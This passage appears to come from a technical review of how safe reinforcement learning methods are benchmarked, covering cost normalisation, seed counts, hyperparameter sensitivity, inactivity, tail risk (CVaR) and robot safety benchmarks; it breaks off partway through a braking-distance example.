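Comparisons across many tasks have another difficulty, which is that a return of 30 may be excellent in one task and terrible in the next. Liu and colleagues' 2023 datasets for offline safe learning, known as DSRL, come with a widely used solution. In offline learning the agent never acts during training and learns only from recorded episodes. DSRL rescales both quantities:

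$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}, \qquad C_{\text{norm}} = \frac{C}{d}$$

Here R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest returns in the task's dataset, and a normalised cost of at most 1 means that the policy meets the limit. A small constant added to the numerator and denominator prevents division by zero when d is 0. Normalisation lets results from dozens of tasks fit in one table, with the same pass mark for each.

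The rescaling depends on the dataset, though. If the highest return (R_max) of 50 came from an episode that cut through every hazard, a policy with the best possible safe return of 34 might score only 0.68. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies datasets with few or no unsafe samples, which are common where people step in before a robot hits something. Such a dataset could have a lower R_max, which would give the same policy a higher score.

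Averaging normalised costs can also hide a violation. DSRL averages its results over several cost limits. Suppose a policy's cost is 30 whether the limit is 20, 40 or 80. Its normalised costs are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. Their average is 0.875, which is below 1, so the policy appears safe even though it exceeded the strictest limit by 50%.

### Curves over several limits

An experimenter can put off choosing a limit by training each method at several limits and plotting return against cost. If one method's curve lies above another's everywhere, that method is better at every limit tested, and readers can look up the return at the limit they care about. Each score described so far amounts to a rule for choosing one point on this plot. Under a pass mark, the best point is the highest one to the left of a vertical line at d. Under a ratio, it is the point on the steepest line from the origin, and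 under a penalised sum, it is the point that a line of slope w touches first when lowered from above.

Curves often cross, and then the better method depends on the limit. They also take many runs to produce, since five limits and ten seeds require fifty training runs per method on every task. With fewer runs, the curve may not show a trade-off. Tetteh and Fleming set limits of 15, 25 and 35 for one of their methods, with a single run at 15 and at 35 and three at 25. Over the last ten epochs, the costs averaged 42.5, 43.8 and 46.5. The average cost rose by only 4 between the lowest and highest limits, and it exceeded the limit every time. A plot with the limit on the horizontal axis would suggest three different trade-offs, although the policies had made roughly the same one, so the horizontal axis should show the measured cost.

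### Low cost through inactivity

An agent can end up inactive because its training algorithm works as designed. Wagner and colleagues prove this for an idealised version of CPO with a cost limit of zero. In their example, an agent earns reward by entering a place where one of two actions risks a cost. The best policy always enters and takes the harmless action. But when CPO can't reach zero cost in one update, it updates the policy only to reduce cost as fast as possible. Entering less often reduces cost immediately, so the agent never again enters more often than it did at the start. An agent that starts out entering half the time can earn at most half of the best safe return.

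Learning from demonstrations can have a similar effect when nobody has written down a cost function. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) describes methods that estimate the probability that each step is safe and multiply these probabilities over the whole path. One unfamiliar step can then make the entire path look unsafe, which pushes the agent to behave very conservatively. Even if each of 1,000 steps has a 0.99 probability of being safe, the product is about 0.00004.

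Tetteh and Fleming give the most detailed measurements of inactivity. They used FormulaOne, a Safety-Gymnasium racing task in which a car has 1,000 steps to follow a walled track through seven stages. Each collision with a wall or one of 200 barriers adds to the cost. They evaluated 20 policies trained with six methods, each for 50 episodes. No policy completed any stage in the 1,000 episodes. Reaching the first goal would have earned a bonus of 10, and no method's average return was above 1.5.

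Across the six method averages, cost correlated at 0.978 with the length of the path the car drove and at 0.991 with net progress, which is how much closer the car got to its goal. The table also includes the two corresponding ratios. Three of the methods are Lagrangian variants that give the car a bonus when an image model's description of the scene looks favourable.

| Method | Mean cost | Path length | Net progress | Cost per unit of path | Cost per unit of progress |
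|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 342.0 | 5.69 | 2.29 | 60 | 149 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian | 85.8 | 3.47 | 1.05 | 25 | 82 |
| CPO | 38.9 | 2.23 | 0.53 | 17 | 73 |
| Image bonus | 21.6 | 1.91 | 0.57 | 11 | 38 |
| Image bonus, image term in multiplier | 22.6 | 2.14 | 0.55 | 11 | 41 |
| Same, bonus weighted by confidence | 15.7 | 2.31 | 0.40 | 7 | 40 |

The correlation of 0.978 overstates how closely cost follows movement. It was calculated from only six points, and the two methods that travelled furthest account for much of it. Across 950 individual episodes, the correlation was 0.382. This excludes one run that had saved only its untrained policy. The four methods with the shortest paths drove similar distances, yet their costs differed by a factor of 2.5. PPO drove about two and a half times as far as the method with the lowest cost, but its cost was 22 times as high.

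The constrained policies therefore did more than drive less, but it is unclear whether they drove better. The barriers are much denser around the goals, so a car that stops early also avoids the hardest part of the track. The choice of ratio also matters. Per unit of path, the method in the last row looks clearly safest, but per unit of progress, the three image-based methods are practically level. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that low cost on this task isn't enough to show safer control, which seems right even with the weaker correlation.

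Reporting return alongside safety violations should reveal an inactive policy, but only if the return measures task performance. The image bonus adds to the return at every step, even when the car makes little progress. One version of the confidence-weighted method had an average return of 31.8 in the training logs and a return of 0.06 in an evaluation without the bonus.

Partial inactivity is harder to spot. On the hardest level of MetaDrive, a driving simulator, 19.4% of episodes had a cost above 100 with the confidence-weighted method, compared with 31.6% with the ordinary Lagrangian method. But 28.6% of the confidence-weighted method's episodes had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% for the Lagrangian method. Excluding these low-activity episodes changes the high-cost rates to about 27% and 33%, which halves the gap. The confidence-weighted method also had a higher average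 return, −468 compared with −653, but episodes with zero return would also raise averages that far below zero.

### Four outcomes instead of two rates

Evaluators can sort episodes into safe successes, unsafe successes, safe failures and unsafe failures, depending on whether the agent completed the task and whether it broke the safety criterion. This distinguishes an idle robot, which produces safe failures, from one that finishes the job but knocks someone over, which is an unsafe success. On FormulaOne, where success meant completing a stage and a cost above 25 counted as unsafe, the method with the lowest cost had 86.8% safe failures and 13.2% unsafe failures. PPO had 26% and 74%. Neither method had any successes, which violation rates alone would not show.

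The count doesn't reflect the size of a violation, and it needs a clear definition of success, which a task like running as fast as possible lacks. It suits robot arms well because their tasks usually have a definite end. Two recent benchmarks use the count, or rates that imply it, for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes 66 simulated scenarios with hazards such as hot pans, fragile objects and narrow gaps. A monitor tracks contact force, heat, clearance, the distance between a robot's two arms, and the order of steps. Crossing the hard limit for any of these makes the episode unsafe. Cost starts to accumulate in a warning zone before each limit, so a policy that repeatedly comes close to a hot pan gets a higher cost than one that keeps its distance.

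In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks of two existing benchmarks unchanged and checked the robots' movements afterwards. They tested 18 policies on LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks, and nine on the kitchen tasks of RoboCasa-365, in 22,500 episodes altogether. Eight kinds of rule forbid, for example, contact forces above 200 newtons, moving a bystander object by more than 5 mm, and tilting a held object by more than 15°. A rule applies only where it makes sense, so a robot may tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

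The next table gives the outcomes as percentages of episodes. The SafeVLA-Bench rows are calculated from the published rates of success, safety and unsafe success. The two benchmarks have different tasks and rules, so rows can be compared only within the same set of tasks.

| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ForesightSafety-VLA** | | | | |
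| OpenVLA-oft | 42 | 6 | 37 | 15 |
| RDT | 30 | 10 | 34 | 26 |
| DP | 24 | 10 | 34 | 32 |
| ACT | 20 | 12 | 31 | 37 |
| **SafeVLA-Bench, tabletop** | | | | |
| VLA-Adapter | 80.6 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| OpenVLA-7B | 58.6 | 10.8 | 18.8 | 11.8 |
| **SafeVLA-Bench, kitchen** | | | | |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 44.2 | 37.7 | 5.9 | 12.2 |
| π₀ | 20.1 | 12.3 | 24.0 | 43.6 |

Policies with high success rates still committed many violations. Fifteen of the 18 tabletop policies succeeded more than 90% of the time, yet 18% to 28% of their episodes were unsafe. In the kitchen, each policy broke a rule in 38% to 56% of its successful episodes. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate of the nine kitchen policies, 81.9%, but ranked sixth for safety.

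The unsafe-success rate can be misleading on its own. The policy π₀ had the lowest rate in the kitchen, mainly because it seldom succeeded. Nearly 44% of its episodes were unsafe failures, and its violations were on average the most severe of the nine policies. Inactivity doesn't explain the safety figures in this benchmark. Fan and colleagues looked for safe failures in which the robot never touched anything. They found none in 70 of the 81 combinations of policy and task set, and a rate of at most 7.2% in the rest.

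Lyu and colleagues also condense the four outcomes into a safety-adjusted success rate, which counts only safe successes and discounts each one by its accumulated cost. This score ranges from 0.35 for OpenVLA-oft to 0.12 for ACT. But every failure scores zero, so a policy that fails by stopping in time can score the same as one that fails by breaking things. The four-way count separates these failures, and it shows that 29% of OpenVLA-oft's failures were unsafe, compared with 54% of ACT's.

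The absolute rates in SafeVLA-Bench depend heavily on the force limit. Halving it to 100 newtons lowers the average share of safe tabletop episodes from 78% to 61%, and raising it to 500 newtons increases the share to 87%. Many tabletop force violations last a single control step of 50 milliseconds, and the simulator may not compute such brief forces accurately. When Fan and colleagues counted only forces that stayed above the limit for two consecutive steps, 64% of the tabletop force violations disappeared. On this count, the gap between success and safety is smaller, but the fifteen policies with high success rates still had 10% to 22% unsafe episodes.

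Benchmark results differ on whether more capable policies are safer. Lyu and colleagues say that they generally are, and the four policies in their table rank in the same order on success and safety. Fan and colleagues found only a weak link within a given set of tasks. Among five kitchen policies tested from the same starting situations, success ranged from 43% to 82%, while the share of safe episodes stayed between 49% and 52%. Both findings may hold. The policies in Lyu and colleagues' table succeeded in only 32% to 48% of episodes, so much of the harm may come from clumsiness, which better control reduces. Other violations seem to be part of how policies complete a task. On four of 58 tasks, more than half of every policy's successes were unsafe.

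Neither benchmark tested safe reinforcement learning. Fan and colleagues list 16 of the tabletop policies as trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy recorded demonstrations. The other two used reinforcement learning without a cost limit, and 76% and 78% of their episodes were safe, close to the average. SafeVLA, an earlier method with a similar name that does train under a constraint, was not tested. The four policies in Lyu and colleagues' table also learned by imitation. The two benchmarks therefore measure how much harm goes unnoticed when neither training nor evaluation accounts for it.

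Fan and colleagues also used their safety labels for training. From 1,600 episodes of the policy π₀.₅ on one set of tabletop tasks, they made 607 pairs of successful episodes. Each pair had one safe and one unsafe episode that began in the same situation, and they trained the policy to prefer the safe one. On average over three seeds, the share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while success fell only slightly, from 99.5% to 98.7%. The share of episodes that were both safe and successful rose from 85.0% to 90.5%.

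## What benchmark comparisons show

Researchers usually compare safe reinforcement learning methods on a small family of simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. The results are mostly inconsistent about which method is best, partly because the ranking depends on the number of seeds, the tuning and which policy is evaluated. They are more consistent about which tasks are hard.

### The usual tasks and the limit of 25

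Safety Gym used three robots: the simple one described earlier, a car with two driven wheels, and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Each robot had three kinds of task, which were reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box to a goal. With two densities of hazards, this made 18 tasks with a safety constraint. Ray and colleagues used the limit of 25 for all 18, and later benchmarks adopted it. *Safety-Gymnasium* kept the navigation tasks and added robots that run under a speed limit.

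In the 2019 experiments, Ray and colleagues measured each method's excess cost as a percentage of the excess cost of PPO, which ignored cost. Averaged over the 18 tasks, the figure was 59% for CPO and 2% to 3% for the two Lagrangian methods. But the Lagrangian methods earned 24% and 33% of PPO's return, compared with 78% for CPO, and on Doggo they earned about 5% or less. The result contradicted the paper that had introduced CPO two years earlier. The experiments used three seeds and hand-tuned settings, which Ray and colleagues warned might not show each algorithm at its best.

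OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a documentation page for a safe reinforcement learning library, reports different results for Safety-Gymnasium after ten million training steps. CPO met the cost limit on all six running tasks but on none of the eight navigation tasks. PPO with a Lagrangian met it on five running tasks and three navigation tasks, and TRPO with a Lagrangian met it on five running tasks and two navigation tasks. These counts are uncertain because the reported spread of the cost in navigation is often larger than its mean. For PPO with a Lagrangian on the harder goal task, the mean was 41 and the spread was 61.

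The same algorithm can get different results depending on which software library implements it. On a one-legged hopping robot, OmniSafe's version of plain PPO earned a return of 2,680, while the versions in two other libraries earned 1,835 and 839. On a two-legged running robot called HalfCheetah, OmniSafe's version earned 3,507, while the other two earned 6,299 and 5,075.

These older rankings are best treated as outdated. Training runs in CRAX are fifty times as long as in OmniSafe, and some methods rank very differently. P3O, which raises a penalty while the cost is over the limit, had returns between −2.1 and 1.6 on OmniSafe's navigation tasks and never met the limit, but in CRAX it ranked first more often than any other method.

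### Wins and safe results in CRAX

CRAX has eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. A point robot reaches goals, circles a fixed point or pushes a block. A humanoid runs under a speed limit or moves forward under a low ceiling. A six-legged "spider" walks while keeping some feet off the ground, a two-legged walker avoids stepping on hazards, and a robot arm reaches for targets. Tomilin and colleagues trained eight methods on all 24 combinations of task and level, with ten seeds each. They counted a method as safe on a combination if its average cost was below 25, and the safe method with the highest return was the winner.

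| Method | How it treats cost | Wins (of 24) | Safe, level 1 | Safe, level 3 | Safe, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | Raises a penalty while cost is over the limit | 8 | 62% | 75% | 71% |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each policy update | 6 | 75% | 88% | 83% |
| CRPO | Switches between improving return and reducing cost | 3 | 75% | 38% | 58% |
| PPOLag | Lagrangian multiplier | 2 | 88% | 100% | 96% |
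| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 25% | 0% | 12% |
| PPOPID | Damped multiplier | 1 | 100% | 88% | 79% |
| PPOCost | Fixed penalty weight | 1 | 88% | 25% | 50% |
| PPOSauté | Shows the agent how much of the limit is left | 1 | 38% | 12% | 25% |

No method did best on everything. PPOLag was the safest, but its returns were often much lower. On the middle level of the goal task, it had a return of 16.7 and a cost of 7.3, far below the limit, while FOCOPS had a return of 73.3 and a cost of 24.6. FOCOPS did well at navigation and reaching but hardly learned to walk or run. On the easiest level of the humanoid speed task, its return was 228, compared with 2,443 for PPOLag, so some of FOCOPS's safe results come from robots that barely move.

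Some of the wins mean little. Plain PPO ignores cost, but it won twice because its cost happened to stay under the limit of 25 on those combinations. On the hardest level of the spider task, P3O won with a return of 0.1. The four other methods that met the limit there had returns of about zero, while PPO had a return of 15.6 at a cost of 136. The table counts these as five safe results and a win, although no method produced an agent that walked safely.

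Other wins depended on tiny differences in cost. FOCOPS had the highest return of any method on the easiest goal task, 37.2, but its cost of 25.1 was just over the limit, so PPOLag won with 34.3. If the same policies had been judged against a cost limit of 26, CRPO would have been safe on 79% of combinations instead of 58%, and would have had five wins instead of three, level with FOCOPS. In the main text, Tomilin and colleagues describe the figures as averages over 128 evaluation episodes of the final policy, but in an appendix they describe them as totals from training episodes. The two measures could easily differ by more than these margins.

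P3O looks less attractive if safety during training matters. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four methods during training on the easiest levels, and P3O was on average the fastest to reach a high return. But it also had the largest total violation on every task where violations occurred, except the circling task. PPOPID violated the limit less than PPOLag on every task where either exceeded it, as its damped multiplier is meant to ensure, although the two finished with similar returns and costs on several tasks. None of the four methods ever exceeded the limit on the walker and low-ceiling tasks, so their safety could not be compared there.

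These results all come from agents that receive exact numerical readings of their own state and of nearby objects. When Tomilin and colleagues gave four of the methods camera images instead, none of them learned a useful policy on five of the eight tasks, even at the easiest level. On the other three tasks, every method earned less reward, and the constrained methods met the limit less reliably.

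### How many seeds are enough

Two training runs of the same method can end with very different policies because their random starting weights and early experiences differ. Researchers therefore average results over several random seeds and report a confidence interval. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on the easiest levels and measured how the 95% interval narrowed as they added seeds. The interval extended about 90% of the average in each direction with two seeds, 40% with three, and 22% with five, then narrowed slowly.

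The main comparison used ten seeds, which gives an interval of about 5% in each direction on the easiest tasks, such as reaching goals, and about 30% on the hardest, such as pushing the block. On the easiest block-pushing level, FOCOPS had a return of 64.3 and P3O had 47.7. If the 30% applied to both, their intervals would be about 45 to 84 and 33 to 62, so the difference could be chance. On the goal task, even 5% is more than one unit of cost, so FOCOPS's cost of 25.1 was well within the noise around the limit.

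A narrow interval can also be centered on the wrong value. On the block-pushing and arm tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results, while later runs varied more. This can happen whenever training occasionally fails. If one run in twenty never learns the task, an experiment with ten seeds has a 60% chance of missing this failure, which would make its average return too high and its interval misleadingly narrow. With 100 seeds, the chance of missing it is below 1%.

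A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The share that actually contain it is called coverage. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested whether intervals in reinforcement learning achieve the coverage they should. To have true values to compare against, they ran eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times each on fourteen classic tasks and treated the results as the truth. They then drew 1,000 small samples at each of several sizes from these results, treating each sample as a separate experiment. For each sample they built intervals with the bootstrap, which redraws the observed scores at random thousands of times and uses the spread of the averages.

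When Jordan and colleagues weighted every task equally, the intervals failed too often unless each algorithm had more than 100 seeds on each task. (The caption to their plot gives 10, 50 or 100 seeds, depending on the weighting.) One alternative weighting, which prevents an algorithm from ranking first just because the weights favour it, gave reliable intervals with fewer seeds, but these were too wide to separate the algorithms. They conclude that experimenters need at least 100 seeds, while many highly cited papers use one, three or five.

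The figure of 100 seeds doesn't carry over directly to CRAX, because it applies to the return averaged over many tasks, with a correction for comparing many algorithms at once. Tomilin and colleagues mostly report return and cost on one task at a time. They justify ten seeds by arguing that the intervals narrow more slowly after five, but that doesn't show that the intervals contain the true value. On tasks where training sometimes fails, ten seeds are probably too few to support fine distinctions between methods. Large differences, such as 228 versus 2,443 on the humanoid task, are much more reliable.

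Computing time limits how many seeds researchers can use. The full CRAX comparison took two weeks on one graphics processor, and Tomilin and colleagues estimate that the same runs on Safety-Gymnasium would take close to a year. With 100 seeds, the comparison would take about five months on CRAX and almost ten years on Safety-Gymnasium. Jordan and colleagues doubt that most researchers have the computing power for rigorous benchmarking at all. They want papers to rely less on rankings and more on controlled experiments to find out why an algorithm works.

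### One setting that reverses the ranking

Running more seeds doesn't make a comparison fair if the settings favour one method. The main CRAX comparison based its settings on ones that other researchers had tuned for robots running without a constraint. Tomilin and colleagues then varied the settings one at a time on three tasks, with three seeds for each value. The next table gives returns on the easiest block-pushing level after 300 million steps. The clip range limits how far PPO-based methods can change the policy in one update. The entropy bonus encourages exploration by rewarding the agent for acting more randomly.

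| Setting | PPOLag | PPOPID | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (clip range 0.3, entropy bonus 0.005) | 25.3 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| Clip range 0.1 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 82.1 | does not use it |
| No entropy bonus | 4.7 | 4.0 | 9.8 | 53.5 |
| Entropy bonus 0.02 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 74.5 | 29.3 |

With the default settings, FOCOPS leads by a wide margin. Lowering the clip range to 0.1 puts the other three methods far ahead of FOCOPS, and above the 64.3 with which it won this level in the main comparison. Changing the entropy bonus alone can also reverse the order, because the value that helps the other three methods hurts FOCOPS. Using the same settings for every method can therefore favor some methods over others.

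Three seeds are few, especially on a task where three-seed intervals had already proved misleading. But the jump in return is large, appears for all three methods, and is mostly present already at a clip range of 0.2. The same change removes FOCOPS's lead on the goal and arm tasks, where at least one of the other methods slightly overtakes it. Its apparent advantage in navigation may therefore be due in large part to the default clip range. The best of FOCOPS's own settings in the sweep raised its block-pushing return from 52.8 to 71.2 after 500 million steps, but it remained behind.

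All the costs behind the table lie between 21.1 and 26.4, so on this task tuning affected the return much more than the safety. A strict pass mark of 25 would still be a problem, since only PPOLag was below it with the lower clip range. PPOSauté was the exception. Depending on one setting, it either far exceeded the limit, with costs of 84 to 102, or met it but in most cases had a return below zero.

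An experimenter can tune each method separately on each task, as Sauer (2025), in *Classification and Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, did. He gave every algorithm up to 96 hours per navigation task to search for good settings, scoring each candidate by its return and reducing the score if the cost exceeded the limit. This is fairer than shared defaults, but an algorithm that trains quickly gets to try more settings in the same time. The search mattered a great deal. On a simple driving task, small changes in the settings of two algorithms could turn a policy that always reached the goal into one that always crashed. (Episodes in these experiments ended at the first violation, so the costs are not comparable with those under a limit of 25.)

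Sauer chose the settings using three seeds and then retrained with five new ones. Retraining with new seeds removes the bias that comes from reporting the best score in a search, which is partly luck. If twenty settings are equally good and their measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 10, the highest score will be about 19 above the true value on average.

### Which policy to evaluate

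Experimenters save some of the policies produced during training as checkpoints. They can report the last checkpoint, the best one or an average over the last few, and the choice can decide whether a method appears to work. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes a run in which a four-legged robot had a return of 2,715 after 688,000 steps. The final policy, after a million steps, had a return of −628, so reporting the best checkpoint would have made the run look successful.

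The two numbers are not quite comparable, because the agent adds randomness to its actions during training, where the first was measured, but not during evaluation, where the second was measured. The comparison also covers only a single run. But the problem is probably common with Lagrangian methods, because their cost and return can fluctuate throughout training. An experimenter who picks the checkpoint with the highest return among those that met the limit will tend to pick one that did well by chance in the few episodes measured. As with tuning, using separate sets of episodes to choose the checkpoint and to measure it solves this.

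Sauer compared settings by averaging their last ten scores, which makes the choice depend less on a single lucky checkpoint. But if a robot has to run one particular policy, an average over several could hide that the last one is bad.

### Average cost and the worst tenth of episodes

The comparisons so far don't show how cost varies between episodes. Tetteh and Fleming measured this for five standard methods on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, with a cost limit of 25. They trained each policy for a million steps, ran the final version for 100 episodes and computed CVaR 0.1, the average cost of the ten worst episodes. They call a policy tail-safe if this average is also within the limit. SAC-Lag in the table is a Lagrangian method built on SAC, an algorithm that reuses old data.

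| Task | Method | Runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR 0.1 | CVaR 0.1 as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals, easier | SAC-Lag | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| Goals, easier | TRPO-Lag | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| Goals, easier | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| Goals, easier | PPO-Lag | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| Goals, easier | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
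| Goals, harder | TRPO-Lag | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| Goals, harder | SAC-Lag | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| Buttons | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| Buttons | TRPO-Lag | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

In all nine rows, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit, so none is tail-safe. The paper's title fits only CPO, which was safe on average, with a mean cost of 19, but unsafe in its worst episodes, with a CVaR 0.1 of 139. The other eight rows exceed the limit even on average, which rules out a safe tail. The highest figure, 18.2, comes from a single run that learned nothing useful.

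Short training may explain part of this. In OmniSafe's results for the same easier goal task, after ten times as many steps, TRPO-Lag had a mean cost of 23 instead of 47 and a return of 18.5 instead of 25.7. PPO-Lag's mean cost was 26 instead of 55. CPO's cost was higher, at 29 instead of 19, and so was its return, at 20.5 instead of 2.9. Longer training could well shrink the tails too, but OmniSafe doesn't report them. The large multiples therefore apply to policies trained for a million steps and may be too high for fully trained ones.

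### Stricter constraints in navigation

If the ordinary constraint ignores the worst episodes, a stricter one might control them. Tetteh and Fleming tried four approaches in 38 training runs, 29 on the easier goal task and nine on the button task:

- Thirteen runs used a learned estimate of whether the agent could still avoid a violation. In some of them, the agent pursued reward only where it could, and elsewhere tried to reduce the danger.
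- Four runs told the agent how much of the cost limit it had left, and replaced its reward with a penalty once it had used up the limit.
- Twelve runs used a Lagrangian multiplier that responded to the worst recent episodes instead of the average.
- Nine runs predicted the whole range of possible future costs for each action and penalised the upper end of that range.

All four failed in the same way. As the penalty for cost grew, return fell towards zero, while CVaR 0.1 on the goal task stayed above about 130 and often rose. None of the 17 policies fully evaluated on that task, including one trained without a constraint, was tail-safe. In the third and fourth groups, runs on the button task had almost no return at any strictness, and their CVaR 0.1 was 200 to 420.

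A policy that does almost nothing can still have high-cost episodes, although inactivity usually keeps cost low. In the worst navigation episodes, cost built up over a large part of the episode. A robot that drifts into a hazard and stops there would produce this pattern, since it incurs cost at every step it stays. Tetteh and Fleming suggest another possible reason for the failure: the hazards lie where the robot has to pass to do its task, so penalizing hazards also discourages the task. Their experiments don't test either explanation.

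The failure is also weaker evidence than 38 runs might suggest, because each configuration had only one seed and the runs did not test every approach equally. The multiplier that responded to the worst episodes used only the last ten episodes, and the worst tenth of those is a single episode. In some of these runs, one lucky or unlucky layout would therefore have made the multiplier jump up or down. A steadier estimate of the tail might have worked better.

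### The contrast with running tasks

Tetteh and Fleming then compared their own method, OQ-SAC, with two others on four running tasks and four navigation tasks. OQ-SAC predicts the distribution of future cost, penalises its upper end and explores optimistically. In the running tasks, a robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. They counted a method as safe on a task only if CVaR 0.1 was at most 25 for every seed. They used three seeds, except for OQ-SAC on Walker2d, where they used five. Each cell below gives the return followed by CVaR 0.1, averaged over seeds.

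| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lag | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Running** | | | |
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 / 0 | 3,255 / 597 | 3,146 / 581 |
| Hopper | 877 / 1.0 | 1,164 / 97 | 517 / 18 |
| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9 | 2,909 / 6.1 | 171 / 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 / 10.7 | 1,273 / 6.8 | 551 / 54 |
| **Navigation** | | | |
| Goals, harder | 4.6 / 358 | −0.2 / 475 | 5.5 / 297 |
| Buttons (point robot) | 1.2 / 397 | −2.6 / 245 | 7.0 / 242 |
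| Buttons (car) | −0.7 / 468 | −0.3 / 331 | 4.0 / 419 |
| Pushing a box | −0.1 / 204 | 0.0 / 76 | 0.6 / 396 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe for every seed on three of the running tasks. On Walker2d it was tail-safe for four of the five seeds, and the remaining seed had a CVaR 0.1 of 28.3. SAC-Lag was safe on Ant and Walker2d, and PPO-Lag had at least one unsafe seed on every task. In navigation, no method was safe on any task. In box pushing, OQ-SAC and SAC-Lag were two more examples of policies that were safe on average but not in the tail. Their mean costs were 20 and 8, but neither learned to push the box.

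OQ-SAC doesn't seem to be necessary for tail safety in running tasks. It remained tail-safe when Tetteh and Fleming removed either of its two main components, on the two tasks where they tried this. They also trained the Lagrangian methods with a target of 10 or 5 instead of 25, which gave a tail-safe SAC-Lag policy on both HalfCheetah and Hopper. Its return was 1,693 on HalfCheetah, well below OQ-SAC's, and 1,000 on Hopper, slightly above OQ-SAC's. These were single-seed runs. WCSAC, which also constrains the tail, was safe for every seed on HalfCheetah and Ant, but its return on Ant was −683.

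OQ-SAC also penalizes cost with a fixed weight, chosen by hand for each task. The weights ranged from 20 to 30 in running and from 0.06 to 0.15 in navigation, where rewards are much smaller. The comparison with the Lagrangian methods therefore mixes the effect of the algorithm with that of choosing a good weight for each task.

Tetteh and Fleming attribute the contrast to how often a policy can be both safe and successful in the same episode. Across 200 further episodes, OQ-SAC stayed within the limit in all episodes on HalfCheetah and in 99.5% on Walker2d, typically with a return above 2,900. On the button task, only 7% of episodes were safe with a high return. On the harder goal task, the safe episodes had almost no return.

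Part of this explanation follows from the definition of CVaR, since a tail-safe policy must stay within the limit in at least 91 of its 100 episodes. The more informative part is that the running robots could do this without giving up much return. A running robot controls its own speed and its track doesn't change between episodes, so it may be able to stay just below the speed limit every time. The navigation tasks shuffle the hazards before each episode, and some layouts will be harder than any the robot has learned to handle.

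### Varying the number of hazards

One way to test this explanation is to vary the difficulty within a single task. Tetteh and Fleming trained OQ-SAC on the easier goal task with 1 to 16 hazards, keeping everything else the same, and evaluated each policy for 100 episodes.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within the limit | CVaR 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
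| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

Except in the two-hazard row, the tail gets worse as hazards are added, while the return doesn't fall much until there are 16. With two hazards, the robot didn't learn the task. It stayed within the limit in 94 episodes, but the ten worst averaged 116, so the six unsafe ones must have averaged at least 177. A high share of safe episodes therefore doesn't guarantee a safe tail.

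No setting was tail-safe, even with a single hazard. But each setting was run with only one seed, and the odd result for two hazards shows how much one seed can matter. The penalty weight was also fixed at 0.06, so 100 unsafe steps carried a penalty equal to about 6 points of return, less than a quarter of the robot's return in the one-hazard arena. The sweep can't rule out that a stronger penalty would have made that arena safe.

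The small number of seeds weakens the whole study, with most results based on only three. Each CVaR estimate also averages only ten episodes, so one episode in which the robot spends all 1,000 steps in a hazard can raise it by nearly 100. This hardly matters for the navigation results, which are far above the limit, but it matters for a result like the 28.3 on Walker2d. 100 episodes also provide very little information about failures much rarer than one in a hundred.

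All the running tasks had a safe tail, and none of the navigation tasks did. The two groups differ in the robots, the rewards, the kind of cost and the shuffling of layouts, and any of these could explain the result. OmniSafe's average costs show a similar divide, which makes it more credible that navigation is harder but doesn't identify the cause. A task that combines running and navigation would help to identify it. CRAX has one, in which the walker has to avoid randomly placed hazards as it moves forward, but Tomilin and colleagues report only average costs for it.

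## Stress tests with disturbances, sensor errors and unfamiliar situations

The benchmark results so far come from policies tested in the kind of situation they were trained on. Outside the laboratory, a robot will eventually encounter a wet floor, a heavier load or a dirty camera lens. A stress test evaluates a policy under deliberately harsher conditions. In published stress tests, policies with almost no cost under nominal conditions often go far over their cost limit after a small change. How far over they go depends heavily on which change the experimenter picks.

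### From a trained policy to a severity curve

In a stress test, the experimenter trains a policy under nominal conditions and then freezes it so that it can't learn during the test. They pick one factor, such as friction, mass, wind, sensor noise, the delay between sensing and acting, or the number of hazards. They run the frozen policy at several settings of that factor, ideally from the same starting situations each time, and plot return and violations against the setting to get a severity curve. Tetteh and Fleming trained a new policy for each number of hazards, so their sweep was not a stress test in this sense.

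Suppose a driving policy trained on dry roads, where the coefficient of friction is 0.8. The car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and an obstacle appears at a random distance between 50 and 150 metres ahead. The policy starts braking one second later. Once the brakes are on, the car needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

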